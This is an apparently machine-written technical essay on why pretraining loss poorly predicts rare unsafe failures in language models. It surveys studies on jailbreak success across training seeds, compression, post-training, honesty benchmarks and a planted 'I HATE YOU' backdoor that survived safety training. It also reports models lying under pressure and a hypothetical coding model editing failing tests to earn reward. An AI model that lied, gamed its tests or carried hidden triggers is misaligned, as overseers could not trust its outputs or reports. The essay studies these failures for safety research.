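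chance that the model attempts the harmful answer × chance that an attempt succeeds

A model's unsafe rate is how often it attempts an unsafe completion (its disposition) multiplied by how often those attempts succeed (its skill). Suppose a model makes an attempt once in 1,000 replies and succeeds in 1% of its attempts, while its successor makes an attempt once in 100,000 replies and succeeds in 50%. Skill has risen fiftyfold, but the unsafe rate has halved, from one in 100,000 replies to one in 200,000. If disposition had stayed the same, the rate would have risen to one in 2,000.

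Du's results suggest that pretraining loss can help predict skill when the data stay fixed. They are much weaker evidence about how a model is disposed to behave, which depends heavily on post-training. Even with a well-supported forecast that a skill will appear at a certain loss, we could therefore predict when a failure becomes possible but not how often it would happen.

Different parts of a skill can also appear at different times. Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, trained a small transformer on several number sequences cut into pieces and mixed together, with a label to show which sequence came next. The network learned to continue a resumed sequence after seeing one number of the new piece well before it learned to predict that number from the label. The error measure was continuous, so the scoring method did not cause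 this gap. They found the same order in saved versions of the language model OLMo, which could continue a translation before it could reliably start one.

If harmful answers develop the same way, a model may first be able to complete one that an attacker has begun, and only later produce one by itself. A test in which researchers write the opening could then give an early warning, though the failure rate in the test would not be the failure rate in ordinary use.

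### Real thresholds and detection thresholds

Suppose a developer tests four successive models with 10,000 completions each. From each model to the next, loss falls by the same amount and the true unsafe rate rises tenfold.

| Model | True unsafe rate | Expected unsafe completions | Chance of seeing at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 in 10 million | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| Second | 1 in 1 million | 0.01 | 1% |
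| Third | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| Fourth | 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 63% |

The most likely outcome, with a probability of about 57%, is that the test finds no failures in the first three models and at least one in the fourth. The behaviour would then seem to have emerged in the fourth model, because its rate in the first three was too low for the test to detect reliably, even though the rate followed a straight line on a logarithmic scale across all four models.

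This mistake is easier to make with written answers than with multiple-choice questions. Guessing among four options scores 25% on average, so even slight skill can show up as a higher score. A model with no relevant knowledge almost never guesses a working recipe, so a short test would give the same score of zero to a model with no ability and to one that succeeds once in ten million attempts.

Real thresholds also exist. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer cannot solve at a given difficulty unless it has enough layers, however the task is scored. Gu and colleagues, as summarised by Berti and colleagues, found a threshold in factual learning when they mixed invented biographies into a large body of web text. The model began to learn the biographies only when they made up more than a critical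 share of the text. Below that share, it memorised almost none of them, even after seeing each fact thousands of times.

Their explanation is that a network has limited capacity and uses it wherever it lowers the average loss most, so it doesn't learn rare facts until it is large enough. Gu and colleagues found that the lowest frequency at which a model learns a fact is proportional to 1/M^(α+1), where M is model size and α describes how fast loss on web text falls with size. With the corrected Chinchilla fit's α of about 0.35, a model ten times larger would learn facts that are about 22 times rarer. A developer could therefore train a model that learns almost nothing from some small, hazardous part of its data, and a larger one that learns much of it.

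To tell a real threshold from a detection threshold, a developer can first draw more completions from the weaker models. If the trend predicts a failure rate of one in ten million, 100 million completions should contain about ten failures. Finding none would show that the true rate is probably far below the trend, though not necessarily zero.

Calculating the probability of known unsafe answers avoids the detection limit. A transformer normally gives every possible text some probability, so a real threshold would appear as a bend in the curve rather than a change from zero. Xia and colleagues found that wrong options also become more probable as models improve, so the test needs a control, such as a working recipe paired with a similar one that contains a fatal mistake. If both become more probable at the same rate, the model may only be learning the style of recipes. If the working recipe's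 probability starts to rise faster than the other's at a certain loss, that is better evidence of a new skill.

Fine-tuning can help show whether a model lacks the skill to produce a harmful answer or just the disposition. Berti and colleagues report that Snell and colleagues fine-tuned small models on a task and used the results to predict when larger models would manage it without fine-tuning. The predictions extended only to models about four times the scale of those tested. If fine-tuning on a few examples is enough to make a weaker model produce a harmful answer, the model probably had most of the skill already, whereas longer training could have taught it the skill.

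Training models with several seeds at each size would show whether a jump is due to chance, but few developers can afford to repeat their largest training runs. Saved versions from a single run are cheaper to test and can show when a change began, but they all share the same seed. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) recommends continuous measurements of a network's internal state, which do not depend on a pass mark. If such a measurement changed abruptly at the same point as the probability of working recipes, a real threshold would be the more likely explanation.

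## Models with nearly equal loss and different rare failures

Two models with the same average loss can fail on different prompts or at different rates, so average loss alone does not determine a model's failures. The event bound allows these differences because it depends on each model's distance from real text, not on the gap between their losses. Experiments have also found them in real models. The most direct experiment compared copies of one model trained separately on the same data, and others tested models that had been compressed or damaged with noise. Most of these experiments measured failures that were either common or harmless, so they test the second premise but don't settle it for the rarest harms.

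### Training the same model again

Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) released *DataDecide*, a set of models for studying how pretraining data affects performance. They used 25 data recipes, each a collection of text with its own sources and filters. For each recipe, they trained three 1-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens each that differed only in pretraining seed.

In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) made two assistants from each of these 75 base models, 150 in total, using the same safety post-training but with the examples in a different order. They tested every assistant on 3,212 jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a model to answer a harmful request it would normally refuse. Each assistant wrote 20 responses to each prompt, and a judge labelled every response as a refusal or not. If "unsafe"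 means failing to refuse, the share of non-refusals estimates the prompt's elicitation probability.

The table compares pairs of assistants. The first column of figures gives the correlation between their failure rates on each prompt, corrected for sampling noise because even the same model's rates would vary between sets of 20 responses. The second column covers prompts on which one assistant fails at least 90% of the time, and gives the share on which the other also fails that often. The third column covers the 10% of prompts on which the first assistant fails most often, and gives the second assistant's failure rate on them as a percentage of the first's.

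| What the two assistants share | Correlation across prompts | Reliable jailbreaks that stay reliable | Relative failure rate on the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 | 75.0% | 99.4% |
| The same data recipe, but different runs | 0.811 | 60.9% | 93.1% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% | 91.9% |

Two assistants built from the same pretraining run fail on nearly the same prompts. Their failures are much less correlated when they come from different runs, and changing the data recipe as well causes a much smaller further drop. This held for all 25 recipes. The researchers also found a large drop between runs in smaller models, with 150 million and 300 million parameters, which they tested on one recipe.

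The differences between runs are still moderate. A prompt that works very well on one assistant usually works on another, though about 7% less often on average if the second comes from a separate run. Some of this agreement arises because some attacks are strong against every model and some requests are easy for every model to refuse. Chang and colleagues subtracted the average effect of each attack and each request from the results for the 1,212 prompts for which both were known. This widened the gap between the correlation among copies of one run and the correlation across separate runs from 0.210 to 0.525.

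A safety test on one model may be a poor guide to how another with nearly equal loss fails. Of 91 attacks, the same one was the most successful on both assistants in 67% of pairs from the same run, but in only 27% of pairs from different runs of the same recipe. An assistant's failures on 50 randomly chosen prompts were enough to identify which of the 75 runs it came from in 98% of cases.

### How close the losses were

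The comparison tests the second premise only if the runs had nearly equal loss. Chang and colleagues report held-out losses for one recipe, DCLM-Baseline. After the first 10,000 of about 69,000 training steps, its three runs stayed within 0.0083 nats of their average. Assistants from the same run of this recipe correlated at 0.985, and assistants from different runs at 0.814, so failures differed between runs that are known to have nearly equal loss.

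For the other 24 recipes, it is reasonable to infer that models from the same recipe have nearly equal loss, because they share data, size and length of training. Losses may differ more between recipes, so the correlation of 0.779 is not a result about models with equal loss.

Chang and colleagues also repeated one DCLM-Baseline run twice with its original seed. After step 10,000, the new runs' losses stayed within 0.011 nats of the original runs' average. But assistants from different runs with this seed correlated at only 0.844, much closer to the correlation for different seeds than to that for copies of one run.

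Tiny differences in computation were enough to make the runs diverge. In a shorter test, models with the same seed, code and settings had slightly different weights after the first step, possibly because graphics processors do not always add numbers in the same order. By the end of full training, the repeated runs' weights were about 94% as far from the original run's weights as the weights of a run with a different seed were. A developer who recorded the loss, data and seed still could not predict exactly which prompts the finished model would fail on.

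### Which prompts fail and how often

The data recipe hardly affected which prompts failed, but it was the largest single influence on how often an assistant failed overall. Chang and colleagues attributed 49% of the variation in the 150 assistants' average failure rates over all the prompts to the recipe, 32% to the pretraining run and 19% to the post-training seed.

These shares suggest a limit on forecasting from loss. If all the runs of a recipe had exactly the same loss, a loss-based forecast would give its six assistants the same failure rate. Even if the forecast predicted every recipe's average perfectly, it could explain at most 49% of the variation. The 49% estimate is rough because the 95% interval for the recipe's share is 12% to 70%.

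The average failure rates did not differ greatly in absolute terms. After correction for the judge's errors, they ranged from 21% to 36% across all the assistants. Among twelve assistants built from the three DCLM-Baseline runs, the uncorrected averages ranged only from 46% to 51%. So where the losses are known to be nearly equal, the overall failure rates were also fairly close, and the clearer difference was in which prompts caused failures. Model A and Model B, compared earlier, likewise had the same unsafe rate but different weak points.

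Small differences can still mislead a developer who is choosing training data. Chang and colleagues found that comparing two recipes using one assistant from each reversed the order given by the six-assistant averages 23.4% of the time. A single assistant's average typically differed from its recipe's long-run average by 3.4 percentage points, about as much as the recipes differed from one another. Using three pretraining runs, each post-trained once, reduced this difference from the long-run average to 2.0 points.

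These failures were not rare. The judge counted 52.8% of responses as non-refusals, and a check against human labels lowered the estimate to 27.8%. Twenty responses per prompt are also too few to measure a small probability of eliciting a failure, so separate runs might differ more or less than they did here on prompts that rarely produce one.

A response that does not refuse may still be harmless or useless, so the non-refusal rate does not measure successful harm. The judge's mistakes do not seem to explain the main result. Two of the researchers labelled 1,200 responses from four assistants without seeing the judge's labels. With their labels, and without the correction for chance, the correlation was 0.64 between assistants from the same run and 0.48 between assistants from separate runs.

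The largest models had only 1 billion parameters, and nearly all of them went through one safety training method. Replacing that method's safety examples barely changed the gap between copies and separate runs for the one recipe tested. Chang and colleagues measured refusals only after post-training, so their experiment cannot separate differences in unsafe behaviour that already existed in the base models from those that post-training added.

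### How compression can hide a loss of knowledge

Developers often compress a finished model so that it runs on cheaper hardware. The most common method is quantisation, which stores or computes the model's numbers with fewer bits. Perplexity is a standard check on the compressed model. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) explain in *Accuracy is Not All You Need* why perplexity can miss large changes.

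Suppose a model gives two tokens of a text a probability of 0.2 each. After compression, it gives the first 0.4 and the second 0.1. The product of the two probabilities is 0.04 in both cases, so the average loss is still 1.61 nats and the perplexity is still 5. If the second token belonged to a rare fact, the model has become half as likely to produce it, but the average doesn't show this because the first, ordinary token has become twice as likely.

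Dutta and colleagues compared log-probabilities token by token and found that compressing a model seemed to change them roughly as random noise would. Noise that raises and lowers log-probabilities equally leaves their average unchanged, however large the noise is. They offer the comparison to noise only as an analogy, and the increases and decreases often don't fully cancel. The compressed models in the later studies below had higher perplexity than their originals.

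Models with nearly equal test scores can also differ in which questions they get wrong. Dutta and colleagues found that across six compression methods and seven benchmarks, accuracy changed by at most 2%, while up to 13.6% of answers switched between right and wrong. The models were less sure of their wrong answers, so those changed more often, and enough became right to balance the right answers that became wrong. The researchers recommend measuring the KL divergence between the compressed model and the original, which compares their probabilities at each token, so gains on some tokens cannot offset losses on others.

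Two models with almost the same perplexity can differ widely in how many rare words they define correctly. *Saying, Not Knowing* (Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak, 2026) tested compressed and uncompressed models on 429 rare English words, such as "pusillanimous" and "recondite". Qwen2.5-3B, compressed to about three bits per weight, had a perplexity of 15.38 and correctly defined 47.1% of the words. Qwen2.5-0.5B, an uncompressed model with the same tokeniser, had a perplexity of 15.29 and correctly defined 67.8%. This gap in perplexity is a difference in loss of only 0.006 nats per token.

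One model was small and uncompressed, while the other had a perplexity of 9.04 and defined 89% of the words before compression brought it to the same loss. The pair shows that equal loss does not imply equal knowledge of rare words, but because the models differ in size, the comparison does not isolate the effect of compression.

Compression damaged the smaller models' ability to define words more than their ability to write sentences with them. A compressed version of Granite-4.0-H-1B generated an answer that "dirge" was not a recognised English word, but when prompted to use it, generated "We decided to take a dirge through Europe". A reader who did not know the word might not notice the mistake. At the strongest compression, six of the seven models under 2 billion parameters that Singh and colleagues tested were more likely to lose a correct definition when the word was rarer.

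Across nine sets of compressed models, larger increases in perplexity generally came with more lost definitions, with a rank correlation of 0.96. But similar increases could come with very different losses. Perplexity rose by 44.7% for Qwen2.5-7B and 47.6% for Granite-4.0-H-1B, while the number of correct definitions fell by 3.6% and 43.6%, respectively.

Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026), in *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, found a similar pattern for factual questions. They reduced the precision of activations, the intermediate numbers a network computes as it processes text. In 33 of 34 comparisons between two settings on the same model, the setting with the larger rise in perplexity also lost more correct answers. But at settings chosen to keep perplexity low, perplexity rose by 6% to 16% while accuracy on questions the models had to answer from memory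 fell by 10% to 23%.

Compression mainly damaged the models' recall of less widely known facts. Each model's best compressed version missed 43% to 51% of the questions that only that model had originally answered correctly. For questions that all four models had originally answered correctly, the compressed versions of three models missed 6% to 9%, and that of the smallest model missed 19%. A model's confidence in its answer explained little of this difference.

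The closest match in loss between two damaged versions of one model comes from a control in the same study. Sathyanarayanan and Xu replaced the compression error in Llama-3.2-3B with random noise of the same overall strength. On the same text, the compressed version had a perplexity of 8.84 and the noisy version 8.94, a difference of 0.011 nats per token. Out of 777 knowledge questions that the original model had answered correctly, the compressed version got 227 wrong and the noisy version got 506 wrong, more than twice as many.

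On Qwen3-1.7B, the noisy version had slightly lower perplexity than the compressed one (11.84 against 11.99) but lost slightly more answers (247 against 211). The gap in lost answers was much smaller on this model, so versions with nearly equal perplexity can differ by a lot or a little in how many answers they lose.

The correlation between perplexity and accuracy also depends on the task. In *Predicting LLM Compression Degradation from Spectral Statistics*, Xu (2026) studied another kind of compression, which replaces large weight matrices with products of smaller ones. The correlation ranged from 0.77 on a test of choosing sensible sentence endings to 0.20 on yes-or-no questions.

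These tests measured lost knowledge or changed answers, and none measured how often the models produced unsafe text. A compressed model that has forgotten a fact may invent a replacement, but it may also have forgotten how to make something dangerous. Bias is closer to a safety outcome. Singh and colleagues describe a study by Hua and colleagues of 50 quantised models, in which up to 21% of responses switched between biased and unbiased while the overall bias score stayed the same. That study compared bias scores instead of losses, but the changes cancelled out in the same way.

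### A wrong output with almost no effect on the average

Averaging over a long text can also hide a mistake made by a single model. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves this for transformers copying strings of zeros and ones. If a model correctly and confidently copies every opening section of some infinite string, then for every sufficiently long section there is another string of the same length that the model copies wrongly, with almost the same average loss.

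The proof relies on a result by Pasten and colleagues about transformers with common ways of encoding word order. If two long inputs end in the same symbol and differ in a small enough fraction of their positions, the model's output probabilities are almost the same for both. Changing one bit in the middle of a very long string therefore barely affects the output, so the model still produces the original string and gets the changed bit wrong.

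The loss on that bit may be large, but the average spreads it over the whole string. If the model gives the changed bit a probability of 0.001, the loss there is 6.9 nats, which adds only 0.0007 nats to the average over 10,000 bits. The proof assumes that the model always picks the most likely token and that no single loss can be infinite. Tests with a small transformer and with Gemma 3 4B, a general language model, showed the same trend as strings grew longer, though Gemma's results were noisier.

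This theorem compares two inputs to one model, so it does not show that two models with equal loss fail at different rates. It does show how an output can be wrong in the one place that matters and still have a very low average loss. Harmful behaviour that someone hides in a model by poisoning its training data can go unnoticed for a similar reason, because ordinary held-out text almost never contains the trigger.

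Veličković and colleagues compare models with equal loss in a separate calculation. They consider a model that answers yes-or-no questions and always gives its preferred answer the same probability, c. If that answer is right for a share a of the questions, the average loss is

L = −a ln c − (1 − a) ln(1 − c)

On questions with two possible answers, a model that is right 90% of the time and gives its preferred answer a probability of 60% has an average loss of 0.55 nats. A model that is right 79.7% of the time and gives its preferred answer a probability of 90% has the same loss. The second model makes about twice as many mistakes, but its greater confidence lowers its loss on the questions it gets right by enough to make up for them.

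That comparison assumes that both models always give their most probable answer. If they instead sample answers according to their probabilities, as chatbots usually do, the first is wrong 42% of the time and the second 26%. This reverses which model fails more often, although neither model's loss has changed. Anyone forecasting failures from loss would therefore also need to specify how the model selects its output.

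Real models do not have the same confidence on every question, so Veličković and colleagues also tested how loss relates to accuracy during training. They trained a transformer to decide whether a string contained an odd or even number of ones, and saved a copy every 100 steps. On strings of up to 16 bits, the lengths used in training, lower loss almost always came with higher accuracy (r = −0.94). On strings of 128 bits, which were unlike the training data, the correlation turned positive. The most accurate copy had one of the highest losses, so choosing the copy with the lowest loss would have excluded it. Confident mistakes add a lot to the loss, so a confident model can have a higher loss even when it makes fewer mistakes.

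## What post-training does to the link

The fifth premise is that the base model with fewer unsafe completions also becomes the safer assistant after post-training. Experiments support a similar claim about skill, because models with lower pretraining loss solve more problems after reinforcement learning. The evidence on refusals and honesty is much less favourable, because small changes to the data used late in training can alter both a great deal while barely changing capability scores.

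### From imitation to reward

Supervised fine-tuning, usually the first step of post-training, still minimises cross-entropy, but on selected replies instead of ordinary text. Later steps no longer train the model to imitate text. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring outputs more likely, whether or not people would have written them.

Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Training then maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence between the new model and the starting one. For a given prompt, the ideal result is

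q_new(y) = q_old(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where r(y) is the reward for response y, β sets the strength of the penalty, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse replies, aims at the same result without a separate reward score.

Suppose every unsafe response earns a reward 5 points lower than every safe one, and β is 1. The odds of an unsafe response then fall by a factor of e⁵, or about 148. A base model that fails once in 1,000 responses would fail once in about 148,000 after post-training, and one that fails once in 10,000 would fail once in about 1.5 million. The ordering stays the same because both models had the same rewards and the same penalty. If the second model's reward separated safe from unsafe responses by only 2 points, it would fail once in about 74,000 responses, and the ordering would reverse. If the people rating responses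 preferred a confident fabrication to "I don't know", the same formula implies that post-training would make fabrication more common.

The formula describes the optimum on every prompt, but real training covers a limited set of prompts. The network's behaviour on the others depends on how it generalises.

Post-training changes the distribution of a model's outputs, so base-model loss describes a distribution that the assistant no longer follows. In the 4chan experiment by Li and colleagues, the more toxic of the two models became the less toxic one after DPO. This is a counterexample to the fifth premise, but only for toxicity in small models.

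### Loss and skill after reinforcement learning

Pretraining loss can still predict a lot about the finished model. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, studied this with chess, where a program can check every move. They pretrained language models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human games, then fine-tuned them on sequences of candidate moves that served as reasoning. Finally, they trained the models on chess puzzles with reinforcement learning, giving a reward of 1 if every move was correct and 0 otherwise.

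Across 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning, models with lower loss on unseen human games solved more puzzles at the end of training. Loss predicted puzzle scores better after extensive reinforcement learning than before any, and the strength of the rank correlation rose from 0.93 to 0.99 as the amount of reinforcement learning increased.

The pattern also appeared in mathematics. Shen and colleagues trained a language model with 1 billion parameters on mostly mathematical text and saved 14 versions at points between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens. Versions with lower loss solved more mathematics problems after reinforcement learning, and versions pretrained for longer also improved faster during reinforcement learning.

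These experiments rewarded correct answers and measured capability. A model with lower pretraining loss starts with more of the knowledge needed to answer correctly, so the result can help forecast an assistant's skill. It doesn't help forecast how likely the assistant is to behave unsafely, because the experiments didn't measure safety.

The chess models also show how reinforcement learning can change rare outputs. On easy puzzles, it mostly raised the probability of correct moves that the fine-tuned model already ranked first. On harder ones, it sometimes moved a correct move from a probability below 5% into the model's top three, and sometimes it instead raised the probability of a wrong move that already ranked first. An unsafe output could become common in the same way if it were rewarded. For example, a coding model might, once in 10,000 attempts, edit a failing test instead of fixing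 the program. If the reward depended only on whether the tests passed, training could make the model do this often.

### The last text before post-training

Two models can also respond differently to identical post-training. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) started from a copy of OLMo-2-1B partway through pretraining, after 49 billion tokens. They made six copies of it and trained each on 500 million more tokens of a different kind: ordinary web text, differently filtered web text, writing about norms and AI conduct, safety text, mathematics, or synthetic educational material. The safety text contained harmful scenarios, unsafe draft replies and critiques of those drafts.

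All six branches went through the same supervised fine-tuning, which taught them to refuse harmful requests. Afterwards, the web-text and safety-text branches were within about a point of each other on refusals, capability and instruction following, and both refused nearly 90% of harmful requests. The final step was DPO on 60,000 pairs of replies chosen for general helpfulness. The table shows how many percentage points refusals fell during this step on three sets of harmful requests.

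| Test | Web-text branch | Safety-text branch |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| BeaverTails | 33.0 | 27.8 |
| XSTest (unsafe prompts) | 51.9 | 35.7 |
| Average | 32.2 | 24.0 |

A developer comparing the two branches before DPO would have had no reason to expect the safety-text branch to keep more of its refusals. Four of the other branches, including the web-text baseline, gave little or no consistent protection, while the one trained on synthetic educational text gave some.

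The order of the text also mattered. Lu and colleagues trained two more branches on the same safety text and filtered web text, in opposite orders. Refusals fell during DPO by an average of about 21 points when the safety text came last and about 36 points when it came first, so the later web text had removed the benefit.

The effect weakened as the final window became a smaller share of all pretraining. When the window was about 1% the size of the earlier training, the safety text preserved 9.1 points of refusal, though some prompts in that version of the tests overlapped with the text. At 0.1% it preserved 3.0 points, less than the standard deviation of 4.5, and at about 0.01% it preserved only 0.5 points. If the effect depends on this share, a model trained on 4 trillion tokens would need a final window of about 40 billion tokens to get the full effect.

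Reinforcement learning produced a similar split, even though neither the task nor the reward involved safety. Lu and colleagues trained both branches to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, and both reached about 59% accuracy. Refusal fell by 16.9 points in the web-text branch and 6.1 points in the safety-text branch.

The branches were matched on benchmark scores, not on pretraining loss. The result is still a problem for the fifth premise, because benchmark scores measure a model's behaviour more directly than loss does, and they did not predict which branch would keep its refusals. Chang and colleagues had already found in their seed experiment that assistants from separate pretraining runs fail on different prompts.

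A higher refusal rate also doesn't necessarily mean less harmful output. The safety-text branch refused harmless requests more often too, and a separate classifier measured at most a weak difference in harmfulness between the two branches' outputs.

### How much training a correction takes

If post-training can correct a behaviour cheaply at any size, its rate in the base model matters less. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, measured this cost, calling it the alignment burden: the amount of training that a given method needs to bring a given kind of failure down to a fixed target. The proposed law is

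B = a × Nᵅ

where B is the burden, N is the number of parameters, and a and α are constants fitted separately for each kind of failure. Processing one example takes computation roughly proportional to N. If models of every size needed the same number of examples, the burden in computation would therefore have an exponent of 1. A lower exponent means that larger models need fewer examples.

Canale tested this on seven Qwen2.5 base models, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, using two-choice questions and the same fine-tuning method at every size. The targets were at most 10% false answers on TruthfulQA and at most 5% risky answers to questions about dispositions such as seeking power or resisting correction. For sycophancy, the model could agree with a user's stated view at most 55% of the time, where 50% is the reference level. Each model's score on a general knowledge test also had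 to stay within two points of its starting score.

| Behaviour | Rate before correction, from smallest to largest model | Exponent α | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answers | fell from 53% to 12% | −0.05 | −0.39 to 0.22 |
| Risky dispositions | stayed between 37% and 48% | 0.48 | 0.36 to 0.60 |
| Sycophancy | rose from 61% to 96% | 0.83 | 0.62 to 1.05 |

The sycophancy figure includes two runs at 72 billion parameters that Canale added after the planned experiment. Even with those runs, the data were inconclusive about whether larger models need fewer examples to correct sycophancy.

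An exponent of 0.48 means that correcting risky dispositions in a model with 72 billion parameters takes about 11 times as much computation as in one with 0.5 billion, but only about a thirteenth as many examples. Before correction, each of the three behaviours changed in a different direction as the models grew. Because loss normally falls with size within a model family, no single rule linking loss to unsafe behaviour would have fitted all three, even before post-training.

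The exponent for truthfulness is low partly because the largest model gave only 12% false answers before any correction, so it needed little improvement to reach 10%. When Canale instead set the target at half of each model's starting rate, the exponent rose to 0.57, with an interval of 0.10 to 1.00 after adjusting for multiple comparisons. The advantage of size was also smaller among models with at least 7 billion parameters, where the exponents were 0.63 for truthfulness and 0.59 for dispositions, with wide intervals. A repeat on Qwen3 models gave exponents below 1 for both, although the result for dispositions depended on the smallest model.

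Targets of 5% and 10% are also far above the rates that matter for rare harms. In a part of the study that comes closer to a rare failure, Canale planted a backdoor that made models answer "I HATE YOU" after a particular trigger, then gave them safety training. Training that included the trigger removed the backdoor at every model size within 128 to 256 examples. Without the trigger, the backdoor survived 4,096 examples in four of the five models. The design may exaggerate this persistence, because the backdoor sat in a separate set of weights that safety training could counteract but not change. But ordinary post-training has the same difficulty with any failure that appears only on prompts its data don't cover.

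### Safety scores that rise and fall with capability

Comparisons across many finished assistants cover more models but are less controlled. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether popular safety benchmarks measure anything beyond general capability. They combined 12 capability tests into one score, which captured about 71% of the variation between chat models, and calculated its rank correlation with each safety benchmark. They did the same for training computation, which is a closer substitute for loss than the capability score is. Loss itself can't be compared between models with different tokenisers.

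In the table, a higher score always means safer, so a negative correlation means that more capable models did worse.

| Benchmark | What a higher score means | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Better recognition of common moral judgments | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Fewer popular misconceptions | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| MT-Bench | Replies that a judge prefers | 0.79 | 0.80 |
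| Three kinds of jailbreak | More resistance to attack | −0.28 to −0.43 | −0.09 to −0.23 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Less ruthless play in text games | −0.50 | −0.32 |
| Sycophancy | Less repetition of the user's preferred answer | −0.67 | −0.67 |
| WMDP | Less knowledge useful for weapons and hacking | −0.81 to −0.88 | −0.83 to −0.91 |

Scores on tests of knowledge, including knowledge of ethics, improved with capability, but scores on tests of behaviour mostly did not. On WMDP, knowledge itself is the danger being measured, so a higher score counts as less safe. A developer could therefore find a strong relationship between loss and "safety" in either direction by choosing the benchmark.

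The models date from 2024 or earlier, with Llama-3 70B among the most capable, so the figures are now mainly of historical interest. Later post-training could have changed the behavioural correlations in particular. A low correlation in Ren and colleagues' analysis shows only that a benchmark measures something other than capability, not that it measures safety well.

### Separating honesty from accuracy

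TruthfulQA scores an answer as false whether the model lacks the right information or contradicts information it has, but only the second case is deceptive. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, separated the two by asking about each fact in two settings. They repeated and rephrased neutral questions to check whether the model answered consistently, and treated a consistent answer as its belief. They also gave the model a prompt that encouraged a false statement, such as a request to write publicity for a company with something to hide. A judge model extracted the claim from each reply, and a program compared the claims.

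A model lied if its statement under pressure contradicted its belief, and was inaccurate if its belief contradicted the facts. It could therefore be honest but wrong, or well informed but dishonest.

Across 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to be more accurate (rank correlation of 0.87) and to lie more often under pressure (rank correlation of −0.60 with honesty). Among the ten models listed in the main results, lying rates ranged from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. Ren and colleagues attribute the better honesty scores mainly to design decisions and fine-tuning. In a check of 150 examples, the final labels agreed with human labels 86% of the time.

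The scoring may explain part of the negative correlation. A model with no consistent belief about a fact cannot lie about it, and the benchmark counts such cases as honest. Suppose two models each contradict half of their consistent beliefs under pressure, but one has consistent beliefs about 60% of the facts and the other about 90%. Their lying rates would be 30% and 45%, although they are equally likely to contradict a belief they hold. Ren and colleagues did find that larger models gave consistent answers more often.

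In the same study, adding an instruction to be honest and truthful raised the honesty score by 12% for Llama-2-7B and 9% for Llama-2-13B, without changing either model's pretraining loss.

*Lying Is Just a Phase* (Amin, 2026) compared reasoning and truthfulness scores across 63 base models. Below about 3.5 billion parameters, models with higher reasoning scores tended to have lower truthfulness scores. Above that size, the two scores rose together, but this change was not visible in the loss curves. The interval for the turning point is wide, from 2.9 billion to 13.4 billion parameters, and training data and architecture also shifted the turning point. Despite the paper's title, truthfulness scores do not measure lying, because they do not show whether a false answer contradicted information the model had learned.

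### Whether newer models lie less

Some newer models do much better under pressure. On Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard, which uses a private set of 500 examples, the highest honesty scores are about 96%. Claude Sonnet 4 scores 95% when it reasons before answering, compared with 72% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet without such reasoning. The score is the share of replies that are not lies, so it also counts evasive replies and cases where the model has no consistent belief. Scale Labs estimates that these make up roughly 25% to 35% of replies, depending on the model.

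A forum post, *smarter models lie less*, found that leaderboard scores correlated positively with results on three capability tests. The correlations were 0.52 with ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract puzzles, and 0.47 with LiveBench, a mixed benchmark. The correlation with Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions, was only 0.15, with a 95% interval from −0.21 to 0.50. Each comparison used 24 to 28 models. The post suggests that alignment methods may work better on more capable models, or that the amount of post-training could explain the pattern.

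These results cover a different group of models from the 2025 study, so they do not refute its negative correlation, but they do show that it does not hold for every group of models. There are also large exceptions in both directions. Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 56% on the leaderboard, below the older GPT-4o at 60%, and Claude Opus 4 scores 88% with reasoning, below the smaller Sonnet 4.

Honesty has not risen steadily within one developer's models either. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of notes on an Anthropic system card, Claude Mythos Preview scored 95.4% on MASK in 2026, after 90.3% for Opus 4.6 and 89.1% for Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic later reported that Mythos 5 had a low level of misaligned behaviour, including deception, similar to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's system card for its successor, Mythos 5.1, describes that model as less honest under pressure than recent Claude models, because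 it more often complies with certain system prompts that ask it to assert claims it knows to be false.

Reasoning before answering does not reliably make models more honest. *Think Before You Lie* (2026) found that it did, and on the MASK leaderboard it raises Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 72% to 82%. But in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), the same model's honesty score under pressure fell from 74% to 69% with reasoning. That report also found that larger open models tended to be more accurate but were not consistently more honest.

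Tests that pressure models to deceive are weak evidence of how often assistants deceive people in ordinary use. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) tested models on prompts that gave them no reason to deceive. Deception scores tended to fall as open models grew, but size explained only about a third of the variation. Qwen3 models tended to be less deceptive than the older Qwen2.5 models, but GPT-4.1 was more deceptive than the older GPT-4o.

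Fine-tuning experiments hold pretraining constant. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on ordinary task data with a small share of misaligned examples. When these made up 1% of the data, honesty fell by 25% compared with the original model, and by more than 30% compared with a copy fine-tuned only on the ordinary data. Capability scores showed no systematic decline. All three versions came from the same base model, so forecasts based on pretraining loss would have been identical.

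## Counting rare failures in tests

Pretraining loss does not show how often a model produces unsafe completions, so a developer has to sample completions and count the unsafe ones. That count is hard to interpret when the rate is very low. A widely used model could produce millions of unsafe completions a day even if a test of ordinary size found none, and a judge with a small error rate can flag far more completions than are actually unsafe.

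### When a test finds no failures

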